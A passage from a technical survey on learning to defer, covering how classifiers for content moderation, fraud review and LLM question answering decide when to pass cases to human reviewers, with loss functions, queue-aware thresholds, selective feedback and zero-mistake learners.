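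This happens because the loss weights each possible action by how much it beats the worst possible outcome. If reviews are free, the worst outcome is an error, which costs 1, so a wrong label gets no weight. If a review costs c, the worst outcome is a review followed by a wrong answer, which costs 1 + c. Every wrong label then gets a weight of c, so training slightly increases its share.

This matters most when there are many labels. Suppose a review costs 0.1, the expert is always wrong about some kind of case, and the correct label is certain. By Narasimhan and colleagues' formula, the ideal share of the correct label is 0.92 with two labels but only 0.10 with a hundred. When the shares are so close together, a model with limited data can easily mistake a wrong label for the right one. The problem is therefore smaller for a platform that only decides whether to remove a post than for one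 that sorts posts into dozens of violation types.

Narasimhan and colleagues solve this by leaving the review cost out of the classifier's training and adding it afterwards. In the simpler of their two methods, the model learns to estimate q and e as if the review cost were zero, and the operator then applies the rule e − q > c. If the review cost changes, the operator changes c without retraining the model. The other method freezes the classifier and trains only the "defer" output, with the review cost included.

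They tested both methods on image collections, using neural networks as the experts, such as one trained only on dogs. Both methods improved on the earlier losses at most levels of deferral, especially when few cases went to the expert, where the earlier losses did worse than an ordinary classifier that never deferred. Chow's rule did much worse when many cases went to the specialist, because it ignores the specialist's mistakes. It was competitive in a related test where the second network was larger and accurate on every kind of image. An operator whose reviewers are about equally good at everything therefore has little to gain from replacing a confidence threshold with either method.

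### When the model is too simple to learn everything

Consistency assumes a model flexible enough to represent any rule. A simpler model may not be able to get every case right, so its training should prioritize the cases the expert can't handle. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with a classifier that can only separate two labels with a straight line, and an expert who is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A line fitted to all the data fits neither group well. If the expert takes the larger group, the classifier can fit its line to the smaller one.

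Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Who Should Predict?* that the earlier methods can fail to find a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, even when a straight line for each would be enough. The 2020 loss penalises the classifier for errors even on cases the expert will decide, so a simple model uses some of its limited capacity on cases it should pass on.

Mozannar and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding two lines that do even slightly better than guessing, even when a perfect pair exists. The proof assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computational problems, are different, as most researchers believe. Their exact method is therefore slow on large datasets. It uses an integer program, in which a 0 or 1 records whether each training case is deferred and whether the classifier gets it wrong, and a solver searches for the lines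 with the lowest total error. An operator can add constraints, such as a limit on the share of cases sent to reviewers.

For larger problems they propose a new surrogate. When the expert is right about a training case, its loss depends on the sum of the shares of "defer" and the true label:

loss = −2 × log(share of the true label + share of "defer")

When the expert is wrong, the loss counts only the true label's share. On a case the expert gets right, the model can do equally well by answering correctly or by deferring. Mozannar and colleagues call this loss realizable-consistent, which means that if the model can represent a pair of rules that makes no errors, minimising the loss finds such a pair. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to reach the minimum, but it did in their tests on problems of this kind.

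A noisier problem with 1,000 training cases had a lowest possible error rate of 7.5%. The exact method's error rate was 11.2%, the new surrogate's 17.8%, and the best earlier method's 21.4%. On real data, including hate-speech tweets with human annotations, the new surrogate was about as accurate as the best earlier method. The larger gains came on artificial problems built to have a good simple solution.

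### Several experts and stronger guarantees

A platform has many reviewers, who know different languages and subjects. If reviews are free, the optimal rule is to find the reviewer most likely to be right and defer to them if they are more likely to be right than the model. If reviewers' time has different prices, the system subtracts each reviewer's price from their chance of being right before making these comparisons.

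Training a model to defer is harder when there are several experts. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) analysed methods that give each expert a "defer" output and divide one total among all the outputs. If ten reviewers each judge 90% of a certain kind of post correctly, their outputs take up most of the total. In the direct extension of the 2020 loss, a label with a 60% probability then gets a share of only 0.06. The ranking is still correct, but a post that all ten reviewers judge correctly has eleven times as much influence on training as one that they all get wrong.

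PiCCE, a method Liu and colleagues proposed in 2026, limits this effect by rewarding only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right. Montreuil and colleagues showed that PiCCE also lowers the scores of the other experts who were right. One expert's small early lead can grow until the model ignores a specialist. For example, a reviewer who knows Ecuadorian slang could lose out to a generalist who happened to score slightly higher at the start.

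Montreuil and colleagues instead let the labels share one softmax and give each expert a separate yes-or-no estimate. Narasimhan and colleagues had used the same combination for a single expert. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the separated version did better than the extended 2020 loss in all 36 matched comparisons.

Other recent work strengthens the guarantees. Mozannar and colleagues had left open whether one loss could be both consistent and realizable-consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) provided a family of such losses for a single expert. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, extended the result to several experts. They also proved, for the limited kinds of model used in practice, bounds on how far the system's real loss can be from its minimum when training has brought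 the surrogate loss close to its minimum.

Mao and colleagues simulated two experts, each reliable on a different 30% of the classes, and compared their own loss function with two earlier ones on four image collections. Training with theirs gave the highest accuracy on all four, but the margin was small, never more than about 1.3 percentage points.

The model trained with the new loss also deferred much more often. On photographs of house numbers, it reached 96.08% accuracy and deferred 73% of cases, while a model trained with one of the earlier losses reached 95.78% and deferred 21%. The experiment did not penalize expert reviews. If each review had counted as a tenth of an error, the earlier system would have done much better, with the equivalent of about 0.06 errors per case against 0.11.

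### The cost of collecting expert decisions

The main practical objection to learning to defer is that training requires expert decisions on many cases, which a threshold rule does not need. Mozannar and colleagues point out that every training case needs both a human decision and a true label, and that the two should come from different people. In their example, three or more radiologists agree on the true label of an X-ray, and a different radiologist supplies the human decision.

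A platform that followed this pattern would pay for four reviews per training post. At 20 cents per review, 100,000 posts would cost $80,000, and the platform would have to repeat part of the work when its policies or reviewers changed. Its existing records are only a partial substitute, since they mostly cover posts that reached a reviewer because of an earlier rule or a user's report.

One reply is to collect expert decisions on a small sample and predict the rest. Mozannar and Sontag tried this with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that had human annotations and 50,000 that had only the true labels. They trained a model on the small set to predict when a typical annotator would be wrong, used its predictions in place of the missing annotations, and then trained the full system. Its accuracy was 96.29%, against 95.09% for the comparison of confidences and about 95.2% for the annotator alone. However,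 the system deferred 48% of the images, while the comparison of confidences deferred only 21%.

A platform can also pool decisions from many reviewers instead of modelling each one. Madras and colleagues expect a rule trained on one group of people to work reasonably well for others, because people tend to make similar mistakes. But pooling loses information about what each reviewer knows, which a system with several experts needs.

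*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of expert answers needed for training. Standard training with several experts collects an answer from every expert on every example. The paper's algorithm picks one expert at random for each example and then decides whether to request an answer. It keeps a set of deferral rules that still fit the data, and is more likely to request an answer when these rules differ more about that expert on that example. It gives extra weight to answers it was unlikely to request, so that the sample stays representative.

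On ten public datasets, the method was about as accurate as standard training. It needed roughly 35% to 40% of the usual number of expert answers on tasks with two classes, and less than 30% on tasks with more. Much of the saving comes from asking at most one expert per example. The experiments had one simulated expert per class, so this limit alone halves the number of questions when there are two classes and cuts it by 96% when there are 26. The method also assumes that the true labels are already known. On a platform that uses three reviewers per label, those labels account for most of the cost unless there are many experts to ask.

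A coarser rule needs far less data. If the hypothetical platform already knows that its model errs on 40% of group C, it can check the reviewers' decisions on a random sample of 400 posts from that group. This would cost around $320 and measure the reviewers' error rate to within about five percentage points. That is just precise enough to distinguish a 35% error rate, where group C should stay with the model, from a 30% rate, where deferring would start to be worthwhile.

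## The view that asking should depend on reviewers' workload and on what the answer teaches

Every rule so far applies the same penalty to each review, whether the reviewers are idle or three days behind. A fixed penalty suits a platform that buys reviews one at a time. Most large platforms employ a team instead, and once the team is busy, each new case delays the cases behind it. Researchers who study such systems argue that a model should ask more readily when reviewers have time, and also when the answer will improve many later decisions.

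### How a backlog raises the price of asking

By a standard result about queues, delay grows faster as a reviewer gets busier. Suppose one reviewer decides 100 posts an hour on average, and arrival times and review times vary at random. If n posts arrive per hour, the average time from arrival to decision, in hours, is 1 / (100 − n). Each additional post adds 100 / (100 − n)² hours of waiting, including its own wait and the delay it causes for other posts.

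| Posts an hour | Average time to a decision | Total waiting added by one more post |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 1 hour |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 4 hours |
| 99 | 1 hour | 100 hours |

At 80 posts an hour, an extra post takes 3 minutes and delays the other posts by a total of 12 minutes. At 95 posts an hour, it takes 12 minutes and delays the others by a total of nearly four hours. The reviewer earns 20 cents for the extra post in both cases. Similarly, in Makhijani and colleagues' simulation of the Texas team, 3% more work made the average decision take seven times as long.

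If posts arrive faster than reviewers can decide them, the delay keeps growing and has no stable average. Suppose the hypothetical platform's reviewers can decide 40,000 posts a day and the model defers all 80,000 posts a day in group B, so the backlog grows by 40,000 posts a day. After a week, 280,000 posts are waiting, and a new post will wait seven days for a reviewer. By then, most of its audience will have stopped looking at it.

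The shadow price of capacity is the loss caused elsewhere when one case takes a scarce review slot. If s is this price, the rule for fallible experts becomes:

defer when e − q > c + s

As before, e is the expert's chance of being right, q is the model's, and c is the cost of the review itself. The price s is zero when reviewers are idle and rises as they fall behind. It is hard to know because it depends partly on cases that have not arrived yet. An operator can avoid estimating s by fixing the number of review slots and searching for the best way to fill them, or can use the length of the queue as a running estimate.

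### Capacity limits set in advance

Banks and payment companies employ analysts to check transactions that look fraudulent, and each analyst can check only a limited number per shift. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) points out that most methods for deferring to several experts ignore this limit. If one analyst is better than the model and all the other analysts, those methods send that analyst every case.

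Setting a separate penalty for using each analyst's time spreads the work, but the right penalty changes whenever somebody takes a day off. Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, therefore want the operator to set workload limits while the system is running, without retraining it. Their method, DeCCaF, has three parts. A classifier estimates the probability that a transaction is fraudulent. A "human expertise model" estimates the probability that a given analyst will judge a given case correctly. An assigner then divides the cases between the classifier and the analysts. It uses constraint programming, a search method for problems with hard limits, to find the division with the lowest expected cost of errors that keeps every analyst within capacity.

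The assigner has to consider all the cases together. Suppose two analysts have time for one case each. Ana is right on 95% of cases like the first one and 90% of cases like the second. Ben is right on 90% and 60%. An operator who takes the cases in order and gives each to the best free analyst sends the first to Ana and the second to Ben, which gives 0.45 expected errors. Swapping the cases reduces this to 0.2, because Ana's advantage over Ben is larger on the second case.

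DeCCaF needs only one analyst's decision per training case, whereas the standard methods need every expert's decision on every case. Fraud teams already have records of this kind. DeCCaF uses one human expertise model for the whole team, so it can still make a reasonable estimate for a new analyst with few past decisions.

Alves and colleagues also reject Mozannar and Sontag's idea that the classifier may neglect cases an expert will take. When analysts are absent, the classifier has to decide those cases itself, and they are the ones it handles worst. A platform with a small night shift would face this problem every night. DeCCaF instead trains its classifier on all cases.

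No large public fraud dataset includes decisions from many experts, so the tests used teams of nine simulated analysts whose chance of error depended on the details of each transaction. DeCCaF reduced the cost of misclassification by 8.4% on average. It performed about as well as the competing methods or better in every scenario, and significantly better in many. The simulated analysts are more realistic than an expert who knows five classes perfectly and guesses on the rest, but nobody has shown that real analysts' mistakes are as predictable as theirs.

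A limit on the number of cases per day still doesn't account for when they arrive. An analyst who can review 50 cases a day may receive all 50 before ten in the morning, and the limit gives no reason to treat the fiftieth differently from the first.

### Letting the queue set the threshold

Lykouris and Weng built a model of moderation in which the platform looks at the queue before deciding whether to ask a reviewer. Time runs in short periods. The platform can see each post's type, such as text or video, but learns how harmful the post is only if a reviewer looks at it. The platform provisionally keeps or removes the post, decides whether to add it to the review queue, and picks which waiting post the next free reviewer will see. The provisional decision stands unless a reviewer reverses it.

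A wrong decision does damage in every period until a reviewer corrects it or people stop seeing the post. Let r be the expected damage per period under the better provisional decision, and let ℓ be the post's lifetime, the number of periods for which people would see it. If every wrong decision costs 1 per period, r is simply the model's error rate. For a post that a reviewer reaches after d periods, where d is no more than ℓ:

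expected loss without review = r × ℓ

expected loss with review = r × d

The platform's dilemma is that admitting more posts prevents more of the first loss and lengthens the queue, which increases d for everything in it. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm, BACID, admits a post when its weighted expected loss without review is at least the number of similar posts already waiting:

admit when β × r × ℓ ≥ number of waiting posts of the same type

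The weight β is 1 / √(K × ℓmax), where K is the number of types and ℓmax is the longest lifetime.

Suppose there are two types of post, each with a lifetime of 5,000 periods. Then β is 1/100. On the first type the model is wrong half the time, so r is 0.5, the expected loss without review is 2,500, and the weighted loss is 25. BACID therefore admits a post of this type only if no more than 25 of them are waiting. On the second type the model is wrong 5% of the time, so the weighted loss is 2.5 and BACID admits a post only if two or fewer are waiting. When the queues are empty, BACID admits even posts the model is unlikely to get wrong, and it becomes more selective as the queues fill up.

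Each post in the queue adds one period of delay for every period it waits, so the total delay is the sum of the queue lengths over time. This is why the queue length can replace the shadow price of capacity in the underlying optimisation problem. The platform doesn't need to forecast arrivals or staffing. If half the reviewers go home, the queues lengthen and BACID admits fewer posts until the queues shrink again.

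BACID also chooses which post reviewers see next. For each type of post, it multiplies the number waiting by the speed at which reviewers handle that type. It then sends reviewers the oldest waiting post of the type with the largest product.

### What the queue rule guarantees

Some loss is unavoidable when reviewers cannot see every post. Lykouris and Weng therefore measure regret, which they define as the average loss per period beyond that of an ideal planner. The planner stays within the reviewers' capacity, but its reviewers decide every admitted post without delay.

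Lykouris and Weng compare BACID with an AI-only policy, which never asks, and a human-only policy, which sends every post to review. Suppose one post arrives per period and the reviewers can decide one every two periods on average. The planner has half the posts reviewed and loses r × ℓ on each of the others, or r × ℓ / 2 per period. The AI-only policy loses r × ℓ on every post, so its regret is r × ℓ / 2. Under the human-only policy, the queue grows by half a post per period, until reviewers reach posts only after people have stopped seeing them. Lykouris and Weng prove that this policy's regret is at least r × ℓ / 6 over a long enough run.

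A fixed threshold does no better in the worst case. If it admits every post, it is the same as the human-only policy. If it excludes any type, every post that arrives could be of that type, leaving the reviewers with nothing to do. The two-threshold rule that platforms have used has the same problem.

The regret of both simple policies grows in proportion to the lifetime of posts, while BACID's grows at most with the square root of the longest lifetime. If posts stay visible a hundred times longer, the simple policies' regret grows a hundredfold and the bound on BACID's regret grows tenfold. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no policy in a broad class can beat the square-root rate in every setting, even if it knows how harmful each type of post is on average.

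The square root comes from balancing two losses. A larger β admits more posts, so fewer go unreviewed but the queue gets longer. Lykouris and Weng prove that BACID's loss from unreviewed posts exceeds the planner's by an amount at most proportional to 1/β, and that its loss from delay is at most roughly proportional to β × ℓmax. The two bounds are about equal when β is 1 / √ℓmax.

In a simulation with 500,000 periods, nine reviewers worked for 4,000 periods out of every 5,000 and only two worked for the rest. Reviewers had time for a little under two thirds of the posts. BACID's regret stayed close to zero at every lifetime from 50 to 500 periods. The regret of five policies that ignored the queue was much higher and generally grew in proportion to the lifetime. One of these policies used the true arrival rates and the number of reviewers on duty at every moment to adjust its admissions.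 It still did much worse than BACID because it could not react when the queue grew by chance.

The latest version of Lykouris and Weng's paper adds simulations that combine datasets of real online comments with simulated queues. In these simulations, the full algorithm misclassified substantially fewer comments than existing moderation practice.

BACID assumes that the platform knows each post's lifetime and that the post gets the same number of views in every period. If a post gets most of its views in the first hour, a short delay does more harm than the algorithm accounts for. Ranking posts by predicted views, as Makhijani and colleagues do, handles this better, but it does not determine how many posts to admit for review.

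### An accuracy threshold that falls as the queue grows

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* applies similar reasoning to a language model that answers questions and can pass them to experts. The total cost of each round has three parts:

cost of a round = (holding cost × queries waiting) + (review cost, if the model defers) + (error cost, if the model answers wrongly)

The best policy compares the expected cost of a wrong answer with the marginal cost of deferring, which consists of the review cost and the increase in future costs from lengthening the queue. The second part is the shadow price s. The model should therefore defer whenever its accuracy on queries of that kind is below:

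accuracy threshold = 1 − (review cost + s) / error cost

Since s rises with the number of queries waiting, the threshold falls as the queue grows. In the paper's main experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting query. In each round, one query arrives and the experts have a 35% chance of finishing one. If waiting carried no penalty and capacity were unlimited, the model should defer whenever its accuracy is below 75%.

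The final round is easy to work out by hand because no later queries can arrive, so s is just the expected cost of the deferred query's own wait. The threshold is 69% if the queue is empty, 35% if four queries are waiting and 9% if seven are. The queue holds at most eight, and when it is full the model has to answer. In earlier rounds a deferral can also hold up later queries, so the thresholds are lower still. The same query may therefore be worth deferring when experts are free but not when they are busy, even though the model is equally likely to get it wrong.

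The experiments used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, harder mathematics problems from NuminaMath, and multiple-choice medical questions from MedMCQA. Two small Qwen language models each generated 20 answers per question. The system took the most common answer and used the share of answers that agreed with it as the confidence level. It had to learn from the experts' answers how accurate the model was at each confidence level.

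Across 100,000 queries, the paper's KL-PBD algorithm or a variant of it generally had much lower costs than methods that ignored the queue. The exception was a setting where experts always finished a query before the next one arrived, so no queue formed and ignoring it did little harm.

Knowing the length of the queue is of limited use to a system that is wrong about its own accuracy. A system that skipped the learning and treated the confidence level as the true accuracy did well on the mathematics questions. On the medical ones, its regret (the extra cost compared with a policy that knows the true accuracy at each confidence level) was 20 to 65 times that of the best variant. Accuracy on the medical questions hardly changed with confidence until all 20 answers agreed, and even then the larger model was right only 79% of the time.

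*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) extends these models to an AI whose reliability drifts over time. Its policy sometimes gives up a little accuracy to keep the queue short. During drift, the policy lowers the threshold for review, so that risky cases wait in the queue until experts can reach them. But for some combinations of arrival rate and drift, any policy that maintains the safety standard makes the queue grow without limit, and the operator has to hire more experts or accept fewer cases.

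Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, study a service where a chatbot attempts every task and those it fails to resolve join a queue for human agents. The operator decides how many resources to give the chatbot for each task, and must learn how often it succeeds at each type of task. Giving the chatbot more resources is then another way to protect the agents' time.

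### What the platform doesn't see when the model stops asking

A reviewer's decision also shows whether the model was right. When the model decides on a post itself, usually nobody checks the result. Selective feedback means that the platform sees the true label only for cases it sent to a person. If the model stops sending reviewers some kind of case, the platform therefore stops learning whether the model is right about that kind.

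This makes early overestimates of a model's accuracy more dangerous than early underestimates. Suppose a model is right on 60% of one kind of question, and it should defer on any kind where its accuracy is below 65%. There is about an 8% chance that the first five answers the experts check are all correct. A system that trusts the average so far would then estimate the model's accuracy at 100% and stop deferring. It would get no more labels for these questions, so the estimate would stay at 100% even though the model gets 40% of them wrong.

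If the first five answers are all wrong through bad luck, the system keeps deferring, and further labels gradually raise the estimate. This causes some unnecessary reviews, but an estimate that is too high can last indefinitely.

KL-PBD therefore uses a pessimistic estimate. For each confidence level, it calculates the lowest accuracy still reasonably compatible with the experts' answers so far, and applies the best policy as though this lower bound were the true accuracy. With no answers, the bound is zero. If the model has been right on 90% of checked answers, the paper's formula for a run of 100,000 queries gives a bound of 34% after 20 answers, 75% after 200 and 86% after 2,000. After 20 answers, the system may still defer a query at that confidence level if the queue is short. After 200, the bound is above 69%, the highest threshold the policy ever uses, so the model answers on its own.

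The experiments support this caution. A version of the algorithm that used plain averages became confident too early and did worse. But the algorithm can also be too cautious. KL-PBD+, a variant that raises its estimates faster as answers come in, had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and dataset, in some cases as little as a quarter of KL-PBD's.

### Reserving attention for questions that teach

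Lykouris and Weng first tried to handle learning by using a high estimate of the damage a post might do without review, so that BACID would admit more posts of unfamiliar types for review. They then constructed a case in their model where this pessimism alone failed.

The platform receives text posts and videos. Half the text posts are harmful and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, so each is worth a review. The platform doesn't know that 95% of the videos are harmful. Videos have much shorter lifetimes, so even on the most pessimistic estimate an unreviewed video does less damage than an unreviewed text post. Reviewers always work on the longest queue, which is always the text queue.

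In a simulation of this case with 100,000 periods, about 38,000 videos arrived and reviewers saw none of them. The platform's estimate of the videos' average harm stayed at zero, and the platform left them all up. Removing every video would have been right 95% of the time, and a few reviews would have been enough to show this. The platform never requested those reviews because reviewing a video always looked less valuable than reviewing the next text post.

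The solution was a second, label-driven queue that holds at most one post. A post enters it if the queue is empty and the labels so far do not settle whether posts of its type are harmful on average. Reviewers take this post before any other. Once the labels settle this for a type, its posts compete for slots only in the ordinary way. With this queue, the platform in the same simulation identified the videos as harmful early and had lower regret.

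KL-PBD does not need a separate queue because its task is simpler. The language model's answers are fixed, so the system only has to learn how accurate they are, and it does not choose which waiting query the experts see next. Lykouris and Weng's platform also has to learn whether to keep or remove each type of post, and its scheduling rule can leave a post waiting forever.

When a platform has thousands of types of post, learning about each one separately takes too long. Lykouris and Weng's last version describes every post by a list of features and assumes that expected harm is a weighted sum of them, so a label on one type also improves the estimates for similar types. It also groups posts by how long they take to review and counts all the waiting posts in each group. If it counted only posts of the same type, almost every count would be near zero and the platform would admit far too many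 posts.

### Why early questions are worth more than late ones

The value of a label for later decisions depends on how many such decisions remain. Suppose that 1,000 posts a day on the hypothetical platform contain a new expression, and the model leaves them up. The platform believes there is a 95% chance that the expression is harmless, in which case 2% of the posts break the rules. There is a 5% chance that it is an insult, in which case 90% do. The model's overall chance of being wrong about such a post is:

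0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 6.4%

This is below Chow's threshold of 10%, so a model using a threshold rule never asks. Twenty reviews would cost 2 units and prevent an average of only 1.28 errors on the posts reviewed. But if reviewers are accurate, twenty reviews will almost certainly reveal whether the expression is an insult. If it is, the platform can start removing the posts, which reduces its errors from 900 a day to 100. Because there is a 5% chance of saving 800 units a day, the reviews are worth an average of 40 units for each day people keep using the expression.

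If people use it for another month, the reviews cost 2 units and return about 1,200. If only the twenty posts are left, the reviews lose money. The reviewers' work and the uncertainty about each post are the same in both cases.

Both papers prove that a good system asks few questions purely to learn. Lykouris and Weng show that the number of posts entering the label-driven queue grows at most with the logarithm of the number of periods. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, KL-PBD's regret also grows logarithmically if the model's accuracy at every confidence level is clearly above or below the thresholds. Increasing the number of queries from 10,000 to 100,000 then raises the main term in the bound by a quarter. If accuracy can be arbitrarily close to a threshold, regret may grow with the square root of the number of queries, so it may about triple when the number of queries grows tenfold. The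 paper proves that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in either case.

These results assume that conditions don't change over time. In Lykouris and Weng's model the harmfulness of each type of post is fixed, and in the language-model paper the accuracy at each confidence level is constant. A platform that asked about "cholo" in its first month and then stopped would not notice if the word became more hostile. When meanings change, old labels become less useful, and a later question can be as useful as an early one. To catch such changes, a platform would have to reserve some reviews for kinds of post it believes it already understands, which neither algorithm is designed to do.

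### Forty thousand slots and fallible reviewers

Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers always see a post's true harmfulness, and name imperfect reviewers as an open problem. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, experts always give the correct answer. Alves and colleagues estimate each analyst's mistakes but do not model a queue. The assumption of perfect reviewers determines which posts should get the review slots, as the hypothetical platform shows.

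Suppose the platform's reviewers can decide 40,000 posts a day. If they were always right, each review would prevent 0.4 errors in group C and 0.15 in group B. The best plan would be to review all 20,000 posts in C and 20,000 in B, at a cost of 22,000 units a day. Using all 40,000 reviews on B would cost 27,000. If posts in all groups have the same lifetime and take equally long to review, BACID's admission and scheduling rules lead to the same plan. They admit all of C, since the expected loss without review is highest there, and use the remaining capacity for B.

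Now give the reviewers the error rates from the previous section, 2% on group B and 35% on group C.

| Use of the 40,000 slots | Model's errors | Reviewers' errors | Cost of reviews | Total daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 | 0 | 0 | 29,000 |
| 40,000 posts from B | 23,000 | 800 | 4,000 | 27,800 |
| All of C, then 20,000 from B | 18,000 | 7,400 | 4,000 | 29,400 |

Compared with never asking, filling the slots from B saves 1,200 units a day, while reviewing the most uncertain posts first costs an extra 400. The two plans have swapped rank, although the model, the posts and the number of slots are the same.

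The shadow price explains the difference. With 40,000 slots, one more slot would go to a post from B, where a review prevents 0.13 errors and costs 0.1, so the shadow price of a slot is 0.03 units. Reviewing a post from C prevents only 0.05 errors, costs 0.1, and gives up the 0.03 from B, for a net loss of 0.08. Moving 20,000 slots from B to C therefore loses 1,600 units, which is the gap between the two plans. BACID's rule would give all the slots to B if r were replaced with the number of errors a review is expected to prevent.

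If the team's pay is fixed, its 40,000 slots cost 4,000 units even when nobody uses them, and never asking costs 33,000 units. Both plans then cost less than never asking, but the order in which reviewers take posts still changes the cost by 1,600 units a day.

The operator can also use the shadow price to estimate what hiring more reviewers is worth. Another 40,000 slots would let reviewers cover all of group B and save a further 1,200 units a day. Beyond that, the shadow price is zero, because a review in group A or C costs more than it saves.

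That calculation includes only the posts that reviewers see today. Sending 500 posts a day from C instead of B would leave the platform 40 units worse off, but the labels would make up for that if they reduced the model's error rate on the rest of C from 40% to about 39.8%. However, because reviewers are wrong on 35% of these posts, the model would need many more labels to learn the same amount, and if the reviewers share a misunderstanding, the model will learn that too.

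## The view that a model should ask at any sign of doubt

The hypothetical platform accepts 9,000 mistakes a day in group A because preventing them would cost more than the mistakes do. This is reasonable when each mistake is small and someone can correct it. Meta, for example, removed the Ecuadorian comment and later put it back. But a platform can't restore an account after erasing its data, or undo an arrest that followed its report to the police. For decisions like these, some researchers argue that a model should ask a person whenever it has any doubt.

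The simplest argument for this view comes from Chow's rule, in which the threshold for asking falls as errors become more costly. The hypothetical platform's threshold is 10%, but it would be 0.001% if an error cost 10,000 units instead of 1. One avoided error would then offset the cost of 100,000 needless reviews. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats a learner that must never be wrong as the limiting case, where an error has infinite cost and a question has finite cost.

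The usual standards in learning theory also ignore irreparable harm. Suppose a model makes 1 mistake in its first 100 decisions, 10 in its first 10,000 and 100 in its first million. Its error rate approaches zero, which is normally good enough, but the number of mistakes keeps growing. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that this standard assumes no single mistake does too much harm. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or an attack on critical infrastructure. They want the total chance of a catastrophe to approach zero.

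### Learners that may not guess

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learning problem that forbids guessing. The learner receives cases one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. It either answers each case or outputs "I don't know", and it sees the true answer only when it outputs "I don't know". One wrong answer makes the whole run a failure. The learner must keep the probability of failure below a preset level, and the number of questions it asks must have a limit.

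Li and colleagues use a route-finding problem to show how a guess can mislead. A traveller who doesn't know the prices of the roads tries the shortest route and pays 13. Several sets of prices fit that total, and the traveller guesses one in which both other routes cost 14. The traveller therefore keeps taking the first route forever, although one of the others costs only 12. A more careful learner checks which prices it can deduce from what it has paid. It can't deduce the price of one road on the cheapest route, so it tries that road and discovers the better route.

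The simplest algorithm for the problem keeps a list of every rule that could be the true one. If all the rules on the list give the same answer to a case, the algorithm gives that answer. If any two disagree, it asks and then crosses off the rules that were wrong. Each question removes at least one rule, so a list of |H| rules leads to at most |H| − 1 questions. In Li and colleagues' example, one regular at a bar starts fights and another prevents them. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 89 questions to predict every future evening, although the regulars can form 1,024 different groups.

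El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, applied the same test to a model that learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. The model keeps every rule that fits all the examples and rejects any new case on which those rules disagree. If the true rule is one of the candidates, the model never makes a mistake. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other strategy with this guarantee can decide more cases. They also proved a minimum for its coverage:

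coverage ≥ 1 − (0.69 × number of rules + ln(1/δ)) / number of examples

Here δ is the permitted chance that coverage falls below the minimum. With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and a δ of 5%, the model decides at least 93% of cases. An ordinary learner that picks any rule fitting the examples and decides every case would, with the same 95% confidence, be wrong on at most about 0.1% of them. On these bounds, preventing errors on that last 0.1% of cases may require reviewing 7% of cases, or about 65 reviews for each error prevented. With 100,000 rules, the bound no longer guarantees any coverage, while the ordinary learner's maximum error rate rises only to about 0.15%.

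If the number of rules is infinite, coverage can be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a model that uses a straight line to separate points on two arcs that bulge towards each other. However many points the model has seen, a new point on either arc sticks out slightly beyond the straight line between its neighbours, so some line that fits all the earlier labels would put the new point on the wrong side. The model therefore has to ask about every point. An ordinary learner that picked any line fitting 10,000 examples would, with 95% confidence, be wrong on fewer than 0.7% of points.

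This example depends on an unlucky arrangement of the data. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that coverage approaches 100% as examples accumulate if the points come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped clusters. The test also takes little computation for models that separate classes with a straight line. The operator adds the new case to the examples with one label and then with the other, and the model has to ask only if a line can separate the examples by label both times.

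### What one permitted mistake is worth

In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give an example that shows how often a model must answer "don't know" to rule out every mistake. In a moderation version, a platform receives N different links and knows that exactly one leads to malware.

A learner that may make one mistake approves every link until it learns that one was harmful. It then knows the answer for every link, so it never needs to ask. A learner that may make no mistakes has to ask about each new link until it finds the harmful one. In the worst case, the harmful link comes last, and the learner asks N − 1 questions before identifying it by elimination.

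With 1,000 links and a review cost of 0.1, the cautious learner's questions cost up to 99.9 units, or about 50 on average if the links arrive in random order. The other learner incurs the cost of one error. Asking therefore costs less on average if approving the malware costs more than about 50 units, and less in every case if it costs 100, so asking is well worth it for malware that could empty thousands of bank accounts.

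The comparison assumes that the learner finds out about its mistake. In Sayedi and colleagues' model, the learner sees the true answer after every prediction. Under selective feedback, it might never receive a report of the malware, so a learner that never asks could approve the same link every day.

Sayedi and colleagues proved that a few permitted mistakes greatly reduce the number of questions for any finite list of rules. If the learner may make k mistakes, it needs at most (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k + 1)) questions. For a list of a million rules, this gives:

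| Mistakes allowed | Maximum number of questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 20 | 0 |

With one mistake allowed, the learner counts how many of the remaining rules give each answer to a case. If fewer than 1,000 are in the minority, it answers with the majority. Otherwise it asks, and the expert's answer eliminates at least 1,000 rules, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. If a majority answer is wrong, fewer than 1,000 rules remain, and the learner can avoid a second mistake by asking fewer than 1,000 more questions. With 20 mistakes allowed, the learner can always follow the majority, because each mistake eliminates at least half the remaining rules.

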